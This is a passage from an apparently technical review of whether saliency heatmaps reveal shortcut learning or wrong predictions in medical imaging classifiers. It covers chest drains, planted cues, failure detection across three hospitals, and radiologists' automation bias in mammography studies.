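Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem when a radiologist reviewed the CheXNet reproduction's false positives and false negatives. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as "drain" or "no drain" so the team could measure each group separately. The overall AUROC of 0.87 had hidden the gap between the two groups. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, was also lower without a drain (0.60) than with one (0.90).

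Reviewing errors only works if the reviewer spots the pattern, so the same paper also used software to group the pneumothorax films by the network's internal features. In the group with many errors, 17% of films had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. A radiologist comparing the two groups would have a good chance of noticing the difference. But the method was not reliable. On a collection of bone X-rays, it barely separated the two subgroups the researchers already knew about.

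*Slicing Through Bias* (2024), which also used software to search for weak subgroups, supports this explanation. Its classifier was more confident of pneumothorax on images that showed a chest drain, in both men and women, whether or not they had a pneumothorax. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that these newer models can also fail on particular findings despite good overall accuracy.

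### Cues with no location

Some shortcuts, such as contrast, noise or archive compression, are spread over the whole film. A faithful map would be faintly coloured everywhere, but software scales each map to its own maximum, so the viewer would see a few bright patches where the evidence was slightly stronger. Zech and colleagues' network, for example, could identify the hospital from most cells of the film, but the single-film maps, which the researchers had adjusted to show only the most influential regions, highlighted a metal token.

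Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, looked for diffuse weaknesses without using heatmaps. They measured the strength of the patterns in each film at every level of detail, from coarse to fine, to give each film a profile. A sharp film has more fine detail than a blurred one, and a noisy detector also adds fine detail. Software then grouped films with similarly shaped profiles, without any information about the diagnosis or the classifier.

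The classifiers were trained on Stanford films and tested on films from Stanford and three other collections. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and disease mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. Accuracy was often much lower on films with unusual profiles, though in a few cases it was higher. Developers can use the method to find films that a classifier handles badly. It does not prove that the classifier used texture as a shortcut, because blurred or noisy films may simply be harder to read.

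### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Researchers can't count how many cues heatmaps miss in a real model, because nobody knows all the cues it has learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting the cues themselves. They had noticed that earlier successes, among which they list the COVID-19 work, often involved a cue the researchers already knew or suspected.

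The researchers used X-rays of hands (to estimate the stage of bone development), X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to one class of the training images. To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. The model counted as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the cue. For a normal model, the figure had to stay below 10% for every cue.

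The researchers then compared heatmaps on a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged film, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
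| Normal model's map of a tagged film, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps of the same untagged film | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty model's map of a blurred film, and a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

A developer who suspects that a model relies on the tag will see the tag highlighted in heatmaps of tagged films, but it is highlighted almost as strongly for a model that doesn't use it. The heatmaps barely showed the blur, even to someone who knew where to look. Diffuse cues can matter just as much in real models, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner.

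The third row represents a developer who does not know about the tag and looks only at films without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. Their numbers support this less clearly, because for three of the four methods the faulty model's maps were only weakly similar to the normal model's. Still, a developer has no normal model to compare with, and maps from two sound models can also differ a good deal, as Arun and colleagues found when they trained the same network twice. The condition is also a hard one, because a developer who browsed the training data at random would probably come across tagged films, and would then face the problem of false alarms instead.

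The team also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw dog breed classifiers' predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. In half of the conditions, they were warned about possible shortcuts. The median rating for the faulty model was 4 with predictions alone. It was 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had been warned, so the heatmaps made people less willing to recommend the model but did not lead them to reject it.

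Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. These participants had a warning and used concept activation, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a feature the user names in advance, such as the tag. The participants were not radiologists, and a radiologist might recognise a hospital tag on an X-ray more easily than a layperson recognises a suspicious pattern behind a dog.

### Does Grad-CAM do better?

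A textbook exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tested Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues had not. Every training picture of a car had a small white square in the corner, and no picture of a cat did. On test pictures with the square, Grad-CAM's highest point was on that corner every time. On pictures without it, the highest point was still there 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. A network that has learned to look for a square also uses its absence as information, but a heatmap that keeps highlighting an empty corner would puzzle most developers.

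This is better than the results with the hand X-rays, but the task was far easier, with one small, bright cue in a fixed place. Even so, the book's conclusion is that such tools can reveal a shortcut "but only if you know to check".

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more pessimistic result. It proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal an unknown cue, which works for every type of explanation, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

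### When a watermark lights up anyway

In a well-known success from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation with photographs of horses, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common on pictures of horses than on pictures of cars. The map appears to have revealed what the network had learned.

Clark and colleagues tested this reading with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the training data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the animal. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The network trained on the first version learned the shortcut, since its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. The researchers then made heatmaps with five methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with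 the 2019 settings.

All five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in all three networks, including the one trained on pictures without it. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which fits the failures in the randomisation tests.

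Some of that colour may have reflected a real effect. The network trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures with one, so the watermark must have affected its scores. But a developer could not tell from these maps whether the network had learned a shortcut from its training data. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or the class activation maps that Zech used. In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, a coloured cell in a class activation map does add to the score, so Zech's maps are better evidence about the "PORTABLE" label than a gradient map is about a watermark.

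### Searching for unknown cues

Looking for shortcuts by eye is slow, and *RoentMod* (2025) points out that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand. Several newer methods automate more of the search. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heatmaps with outlines of the objects in each picture and summarises them over a whole dataset. On everyday photographs, this revealed shortcuts present in only a small share of the images, which a person checking a sample could easily miss.

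Comparing heatmaps from two networks can reveal cues that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same group on brain MRI. Their Alzheimer's classifiers used sex and race as shortcuts, which the researchers detected by measuring how closely the disease maps matched maps for those attributes. This method requires the developer to name the attribute first. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses the harder case, where the cue is unknown and may differ between images, by sorting maps into groups with recurring spatial patterns. A person still has to decide whether each pattern reflects a shortcut or the disease.

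Researchers can also look for shortcuts by editing or generating images. RoentMod makes synthetic edits to X-rays to test whether a model relies on a shortcut, which is more direct than inferring it from a heatmap's colours. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) used a model to generate X-rays, which a radiologist searched for confounders such as catheters. Three radiologists then found the same confounders in a large proportion of the real X-rays. This shows that the data contain a possible shortcut, but not that a particular classifier uses it.

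A developer can also choose a model that is easier to inspect. In *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays with an enlarged heart, and it was legible in the model's own summary of what it associated with that condition. The text also appeared faintly in the summary for oedema, a condition the researchers had not tagged. They suggest this is because the two conditions often occur together. The result is impressive, but the planted text was a cue that a reader can recognise at a glance.

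### From a few good maps to a sound model

A heatmap that highlights a film marker is a reason to investigate the model. Many papers also argue the reverse, that a heatmap highlighting the disease is a reason to trust the model. How much a plausible heatmap should reassure a developer depends on whether a faulty model would have produced a different one.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a shortcut, and that a sound model would produce plausible maps 90% of the time. If the likely shortcut is a marker in the corner, a faulty model might produce plausible maps only 30% of the time, so a set of plausible maps would lower the chance of a fault to about 8%. If it is a chest drain, a faulty model would also produce plausible maps about 90% of the time, so the chance would stay at 20% however many maps the developer looked at.

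Talaat, Gamel and colleagues (2024) reported an accuracy of 98.53% for their mammogram classifier in *Grad-CAM Enabled Breast Cancer Classification with a 3D Inception-ResNet V2*. After inspecting its heatmaps, they wrote that alignment with radiologists' annotations "ensures" that the model focuses on medically relevant features "rather than spurious correlations".

They don't say how many maps they inspected or how many agreed, and it is unclear what would have counted as disagreement. For cancers, they expected colour on a mass or on calcifications. For benign lesions, the colour often covered dense tissue without marking any particular mass, and they counted this as agreement too because dense tissue can look like a benign finding.

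The way the researchers prepared the images may have given the network a shortcut that no heatmap would reveal. The positive images were crops around lesions from one collection, and the researchers rotated and flipped them at random. The negative images were tiles cut from another version of the same archive. A network could partly separate the two by differences in processing or framing, which aren't tied to any one place in the image. The lesion also filled much of each positive image, so the brightest patch of even an uninformative map would often land on it. This doesn't prove that the network took a shortcut. To find out, the researchers could have prepared both kinds of image in the same way, or tested the network on mammograms from another source.

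The same habit appears in a more careful paper. In *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell benign bone tumours from others. They report that when the network was right, it "appropriately focused on diagnostically relevant regions". But its input was only the part of the image inside a rectangle that radiologists had drawn around the tumour, so the heatmap could hardly have highlighted anything else.

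Li and colleagues also tested the network on 1,867 patients from three other centres, where the images had much higher contrast. Sensitivity fell from 80% to 57%. The network had made no mistakes on giant cell tumours at the original hospital, but it misclassified 62.4% of them at the other centres, mostly as benign.

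## Can a heatmap reveal that a single result is wrong?

In the studies so far, heatmaps for wrongly flagged films rarely looked different enough to serve as a warning. The model's own confidence was a better warning, though still a modest one. A radiologist reading a flagged film has only one heatmap and does not yet know the diagnosis, whereas a developer checking whether a model relies on shortcuts can compare hundreds of heatmaps and look up the correct label for each film.

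Doctors want to use heatmaps to check individual results. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) reports that five of six neurosurgeons said they would be most likely to look at a heatmap when verifying the AI's decision.

### Confidence as the baseline

Researchers call the task of spotting wrong results failure detection. Software gives every result a second score for how likely it is to be right, and refers low-scoring results to a person. The simplest score is the probability the classifier has already calculated. If the software flags every film with a probability above 0.3, a flag at 0.95 is probably more likely to be right than one at 0.31. This score needs no extra computation, so a heatmap is only worth adding if it catches errors that the probability misses.

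*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared the plain probability a network gives its diagnosis with eight other scores for detecting errors. It used six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. One alternative averages several networks, and another measures how close an image is to the training images of each class, but none of the eight was consistently better than the plain probability. Averaging several networks made the diagnoses more accurate, but did not consistently make the remaining errors easier to detect. The plain probability separated right from wrong results with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most of them it still missed many errors at a false alarm rate of 20%.

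Neural networks tend to be overconfident, but their confidence scores can still help detect errors. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated one model whose confidence matched its true chance of being right, and a second that squeezed the same numbers into the range from 0.9 to 1, so that 0.3 became 0.93 and 0.8 became 0.98. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors because they ranked the cases in the same order. The second model would only need a different cut-off for referring cases to a person.

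### The three-hospital study

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps add anything to confidence when a model moves to a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on the NIH X-rays. The test set had 25,554 films: 21,834 from the NIH, 720 from Stanford, and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam, which the study treats as one site. Each network made one decision per finding on each film, with 12 findings for the NIH and Hanoi films and 8 for the Stanford films, for a total of 303,768 decisions.

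The main analysis covers the flags, where an error is a false alarm. The measure of confidence is the decision margin, which is how far the probability p lies above the threshold t on a logarithmic scale:

m = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]

With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.62 gives a margin of about 1.34, and a probability of 0.35 gives about 0.23. The study also judged confidence by how closely the network's scores for a film and its mirror image agreed.

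To put a number on how sensible a heatmap looks, the researchers used what they call anatomical enrichment. Software outlined the lungs and heart on each film and drew a slightly larger region around them. Enrichment compares the colour inside this region with the region's size:

E = (share of the map's colour inside the chest region) ÷ (share of the image that the region covers)

If the region covers half the film and contains 80% of the colour, E is 1.6. An evenly coloured map has an E of 1. Some hospitals frame the chest more tightly than others, so dividing by the region's size makes their E values comparable. Unlike the pointing game, enrichment doesn't require a radiologist's outline of the disease, so software could calculate it for a new patient.

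The study evaluates each score by its AUROC for failure detection, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC below 0.5 means that false flags tend to score higher.

### Misplaced peaks on correct flags

A reader might treat a misplaced heatmap as a warning that the result is wrong. On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also located, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. The figure for radiologists was 88.8%. The convolutional network's peak fell on an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the NIH, but on pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi.

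All of these findings were real, so a misplaced peak is weak evidence of an error. Even among the outlined findings that the convolutional network correctly flagged at Stanford, its heatmap's peak missed the finding about 31% of the time, and the transformer's missed about 85% of the time. A radiologist who rejected flags with misplaced peaks would have rejected many correct ones.

### Enrichment against confidence

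The table shows how well the margin and enrichment separated correct flags from false ones. The last column gives the change in AUROC from adding enrichment to a detector that already uses the margin and the mirror-image check.

| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
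| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was nearly useless for detecting wrong results at the training hospital and at Stanford. It was clearly informative only for the convolutional network in Hanoi, and even there the margin was more informative.

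The researchers fitted the combined detector on half of the NIH test patients and applied it unchanged to the other half and to the two new sites. A manufacturer could do the same before selling a product to a hospital. The largest gain for flags was about 0.005, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. In Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUROC of the convolutional network's detector from 0.669 to 0.646.

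### What this would mean in Hanoi

The convolutional network raised 1,160 flags in Hanoi, and 656 of them (56.6%) were false. Suppose the hospital has time to follow up only half of the 1,160 flags straight away. The counts below follow from the percentages Chapagai and colleagues report.

| Which 580 flags come first | Correct | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 252 | 328 | 56.6% |
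| The half with the largest margins | 336 | 244 | 42.1% |
| The half with the most chest-centred maps | 288 | 292 | 50.3% |

Compared with a random choice, choosing by confidence would spare the staff about 84 false alarms, and choosing by heatmap about 36. At the NIH, choosing by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping every flag, with 64.8% of flags false instead of 63.6%. Choosing by confidence helped both networks at all three sites, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

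Still, 168 of the 504 correct flags in Hanoi were in the less confident half, so discarding that half would lose a third of them. A hospital could reasonably use the margin instead to decide which films to read first or which need a second reader.

### Why false flags have plausible maps

A confident false positive is also usually based on something in the chest, such as a skin fold that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. The network responds to a plausible region but misclassifies it.

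The convolutional network's maps had a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags at every site. Between 47% and 64% of the network's flags were false, but fewer than 3% of all its flags had an enrichment below 1, so an alarm for colour outside the chest would hardly ever have gone off.

Enrichment had little bearing on whether a flag was right, even though it measured something different from the score. The class activation map rearranges the evidence in the score, but enrichment depends on where that evidence lies rather than how much of it there is. For flags, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin. Both networks passed the randomisation test, so there is no reason to think the maps were meaningless. The transformer's results were much the same with LIME and SHAP as with Grad-CAM.

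One objection is that enrichment is too crude, because a pneumothorax map that colours the heart gets full credit, which a radiologist would find odd. Two studies, each using a single dataset, measured location more precisely with experts' markings of the abnormality, and neither found a dependable sign that a result was wrong.

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, made 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three networks, using films from the same Vietnamese collection. Some false flags were on films that showed a real abnormality, but not the one the network named. The maps for these flags concentrated on the real abnormalities more than chance would predict, so a radiologist could follow the colour to a genuine abnormality and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Maps also covered abnormalities that the network failed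 to report, which the study calls "attentive" misses. For one network, these made up 51.4% of the missed findings and included every enlarged heart it missed.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on a network that graded brain tumours from MRI scans and was right about 88% of the time. They scored each map by how much of its colour fell on the tumour, giving more weight to the types of MRI scan that mattered most to the network. For 12 of the 16 methods, the difference in scores between right and wrong predictions was statistically significant. But the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from one patient's map whether the prediction was right. The neurosurgeons in the study also disagreed about which maps were good, with an agreement score of 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

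Combining heatmap quality with confidence does not seem to help much even when the hospital stays the same. *Explainable AI for Chest X-Ray Diagnostics*, a 2026 preprint by Ademola and Bodhani, combined the two within one dataset to decide when to defer to a person, and Chapagai and colleagues describe its gains as marginal. Similarly, in their own results at the NIH, enrichment added 0.002 or less.

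### Why the relation reversed

At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more chest-centred maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. The detector for the convolutional network therefore learned to treat a chest-centred map as weak evidence that a flag was wrong. In Hanoi, flags with chest-centred maps were more likely to be right, so the same rule shifted the detector's estimates in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same reversal, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM.

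Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings at each site. Infiltration, a loose term for hazy shadowing in the lung, shows how this could happen. The convolutional network flagged it on 195 films in Hanoi, but only 58 films showed it, so at least 137 flags were false. Infiltration maps were also less chest-centred than most, with a median enrichment of 1.33 compared with 1.94 for an enlarged heart. A large group of mostly false flags with low enrichment can make low enrichment seem to predict errors across the whole site, even if it cannot separate true from false flags for infiltration. Within single findings, enrichment's median AUROC was close to chance, at 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

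A hospital does not know its future mix of findings and errors, so it cannot tell in advance whether a chest-centred map will make a flag more or less likely to be correct. It could collect labelled films and refit the detector. When the researchers did this for Hanoi, the detector correctly learned to treat a chest-centred map as evidence that a flag was correct, but the gain was only 0.009 and may have been due to chance.

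### Where heatmaps carried information

Heatmaps did best at detecting missed findings. When the convolutional network missed a finding, its map tended to be more centred on the chest than when there was nothing to find. These were often near misses, with real evidence in the chest that fell short of the threshold. The margin already picks up most near misses, but after refitting with local labels, enrichment still improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi, it improved detection by 0.024 for the convolutional network.

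The transformer's gain at Stanford is useful because its margin alone had an AUROC of only 0.585 for missed findings there. But these analyses were exploratory, and they needed labelled films from each hospital. Chapagai and colleagues argue that such films are better used to reset thresholds and confidence scores. That seems right at Stanford, where the old threshold missed almost every case of oedema. To achieve the gain, software would also have to calculate enrichment in the background, since a product that shows heatmaps only beside its flags would not display the maps for missed findings.

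Heatmaps may also help a hospital notice that something has changed across many patients. At Stanford, the convolutional network's maps became less chest-centred for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare. The transformer's maps became more chest-centred overall. A monitoring system could detect either shift without labels, but could not tell from it whether the results had become less reliable. In Hanoi, four of ten findings had less chest-centred maps, yet the convolutional network's average AUROC for diagnosis was 0.893, compared with 0.829 for the same findings at the NIH. (Cleaner labels in Hanoi may explain some of that rise.)

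*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), the paper that introduced CheXlocalize, reported that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. A well-placed map is therefore some indication of the model's confidence, but a reader who can see the predicted probability already has that information.

### How far these results go

The three-hospital study reduced each heatmap to one number, and a different number might be better at detecting wrong results. The researchers suggest measuring the disagreement between heatmap methods. That disagreement was large in their data, where LIME's enrichment values correlated only weakly to moderately with Grad-CAM's for the convolutional network. They did not test attribution methods designed for transformers, such as the one by Chefer and colleagues.

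Another weakness is that the NIH labels were extracted by software. Some of the "false" flags at the NIH were probably real findings that the labels had missed, which would make any failure detector look worse there. At Stanford and in Hanoi, groups of three or five radiologists agreed on the labels, but enrichment was still uninformative at Stanford. Some conditions also appeared in few films. Only 16 films at Stanford and 18 in Hanoi showed a pneumothorax, so the study provides little evidence on whether heatmaps could expose false pneumothorax flags.

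The study also had no human readers. A radiologist can consider the film underneath as well as the heatmap's position, recognise the supposed lung edge as a skin fold and reject the flag. A heatmap that looks the same for true and false flags could still help by showing the radiologist which spot to check.

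## Do heatmaps help clinicians reject wrong AI advice?

Experiments so far have not shown convincingly that heatmaps help clinicians reject wrong AI advice. In the largest, a randomised study of 457 clinicians, heatmaps made little difference even when they plainly highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. A study of six radiologists reported that heatmaps roughly halved how often they followed wrong advice, but its design does not rule out other explanations. When software misses a disease, there may be no heatmap to examine.

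To catch an error with a heatmap, a radiologist has to notice colour in an irrelevant place, or check a plausible highlighted area and find nothing abnormal. The radiologist must then trust their own reading over the software's output, which many people, even experts, find hard.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system whose suggestions the researchers had chosen themselves. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale, on which 1 means nothing abnormal and 5 means cancer is very likely. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

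| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and correct ones raised it by about 17. The scoring was also strict. A radiologist who chose category 3 instead of 2 was marked wrong, even though the error might only have led to an extra follow-up scan.

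Experiments like this one plant far more errors than a good product would make, so they show how people respond to an error but not whether the product does more harm than good. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews evidence of both benefit and harm from AI. In a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. By contrast, according to Sánchez, the evidence that reliance on AI can harm performance comes from single studies or ones with limited designs.

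*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises research in which ignoring correct AI advice reduced accuracy more than trusting wrong advice did. Visual annotations, which are not necessarily heatmaps, helped clinicians make better decisions. A useful heatmap would therefore have to make clinicians more sceptical of wrong results but not of correct ones.

### Heatmaps that plainly marked the wrong place

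*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test. US hospital clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, lab results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

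The clinicians then saw further cases with AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see the predictions with or without heatmaps. The biased models' heatmaps plainly highlighted regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a clinician who understood them had good reason to ignore the prediction.

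| Model | Change in accuracy with predictions alone | Change in accuracy with predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy from 73% to about 62%. With heatmaps, accuracy was about 64%, a recovery of roughly a fifth of the loss. That difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better. A useful benefit is therefore still possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left more than a third of the loss.

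The heatmaps also appeared to help about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased one (about 2 points). If clinicians had used them to spot bad predictions, the benefit should have been much larger for the biased model, whose heatmaps made the fault visible.

This has several possible explanations. The participants were not radiologists, and some may not have recognised that a highlighted region was irrelevant. Others may have noticed but assumed that the model had found something they could not see. That assumption is not unreasonable, since the classifiers that Sourget and colleagues trained could extract information even from films with the lungs blacked out.

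Radiologists might do better because they know more about what a chest X-ray should show. But Jabbour and colleagues chose faults that a heatmap could reveal. Even a radiologist would have found it much harder to spot a model's reliance on chest drains.

### A mammography study with a large benefit

The best result for heatmaps comes from six breast radiologists at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), each radiologist read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with both the recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps.

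The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS without telling the radiologists, an error plausible enough to escape notice. The shifts affected 60 of the 200 examinations, so the six radiologists made 360 readings with altered recommendations in each session with AI.

For half of those readings, the recommendation appeared before the radiologist made a decision. If the radiologist followed it, the researchers counted this as automation bias. For the other half, the recommendation appeared afterwards, and they counted how often a radiologist abandoned a correct decision in favour of the wrong recommendation. They call this anchoring bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the counts:

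| When the wrong recommendation appeared | Biased decisions without heatmaps | Biased decisions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The least experienced radiologists improved most. Their rate of automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, but each experience group had only two radiologists, so this is a difference of 13 readings. With heatmaps, the most experienced pair still made biased decisions in about one in six of the altered cases.

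The effect was smaller after statistical adjustment. The adjusted odds of automation bias with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them. That would reduce the original rate of 36.1% to about 24%, rather than 17.8%, which would still be a worthwhile improvement.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation did little by itself to protect radiologists from wrong advice. Without heatmaps, they abandoned a correct first decision nearly as often as they followed a wrong recommendation they had seen first. This matters because some products, including Lunit's mammography software, are meant for use after a first reading. The Milan researchers suggest that radiologists also write down their first impression before seeing the AI result, but the study did not test this.

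### Could the heatmaps contradict the planted errors?

The Milan radiologists may have had an advantage they wouldn't have with a real product. The researchers changed the AI model's recommendations after it had produced them. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they contained information about its original, often correct, assessment.

A radiologist might see a compact red patch over a mass that the model had correctly judged suspicious, beside a recommendation that the researchers had lowered to "probably benign". The mismatch might prompt the radiologist to check the mass again and reject the advice. In the opposite case, the model found nothing suspicious and its heatmap was diffuse, but the researchers raised the recommendation. The radiologist would have checked the highlighted areas and found ordinary tissue.

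A deployed model gives no such clue when it is wrong, because its heatmap comes from the same calculation as the result and will generally match it. The radiologist has to find the evidence against the result in the mammogram itself.

The researchers could have avoided this problem by computing Grad-CAM for the category they had planted. Even then, the planted errors would differ from natural ones. A model tends to make mistakes on confusing images, such as those with dense tissue, whereas the researchers could alter the recommendation on an easy case. A radiologist should find it easier to reject wrong advice about an obvious cancer.

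### Was it the heatmap or the third session?

All six radiologists saw the heatmaps in the third and last session, so anything else that changed after the second session could have contributed to the improvement. The gap of at least a month would have helped them forget individual mammograms, but it would not have erased what they had learned about the AI.

By the start of the third session, each radiologist had seen 60 wrong recommendations. Nobody had told them about the errors, but radiologists who repeatedly disagreed with the system might have come to trust it less. They would then have followed fewer wrong recommendations with or without a heatmap.

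Radiographers, who take X-rays, lost trust much faster in another experiment. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), qualified radiographers rated their trust in AI at 3.9 out of 5 before the study and 3.2 after three examinations with a poor system. Students' ratings fell from 4.1 to 3.4.

Loss of trust is unlikely to be the whole explanation in Milan. On examinations with unaltered recommendations, the radiologists were 86.2% accurate alone and 90.1% accurate with AI and heatmaps, so they had not simply stopped following the AI's advice. But practice with the same 200 examinations could also have raised the second figure.

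A better design would have given half the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session and the other half in the third. With only six radiologists, individual differences would still have mattered a lot. The researchers present the study as a controlled demonstration of the direction of the effect, not an estimate of how often such errors happen in practice. Half of the examinations showed cancer, a far higher share than in routine screening.

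In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane cautions that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

A larger experiment with radiologists was less encouraging. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) also planted wrong suggestions on mammograms and varied how much explanatory information the radiologists received. Across 92 radiologists and 15 examinations, the extra information had only a limited effect on whether they followed wrong suggestions. The explanations in this experiment were not just heatmaps, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

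### When the heatmap came before the diagnosis

Rainey and colleagues used an AI model's natural errors instead of planted ones. The model had learned to detect abnormalities from a large American collection of arm and hand X-rays. It was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital, and it classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each received three examinations at random. They judged each image without help, then saw it with a heatmap and answered again. After the last image of an examination, they looked at all of its images once more, and then the software gave its diagnosis and a confidence percentage.

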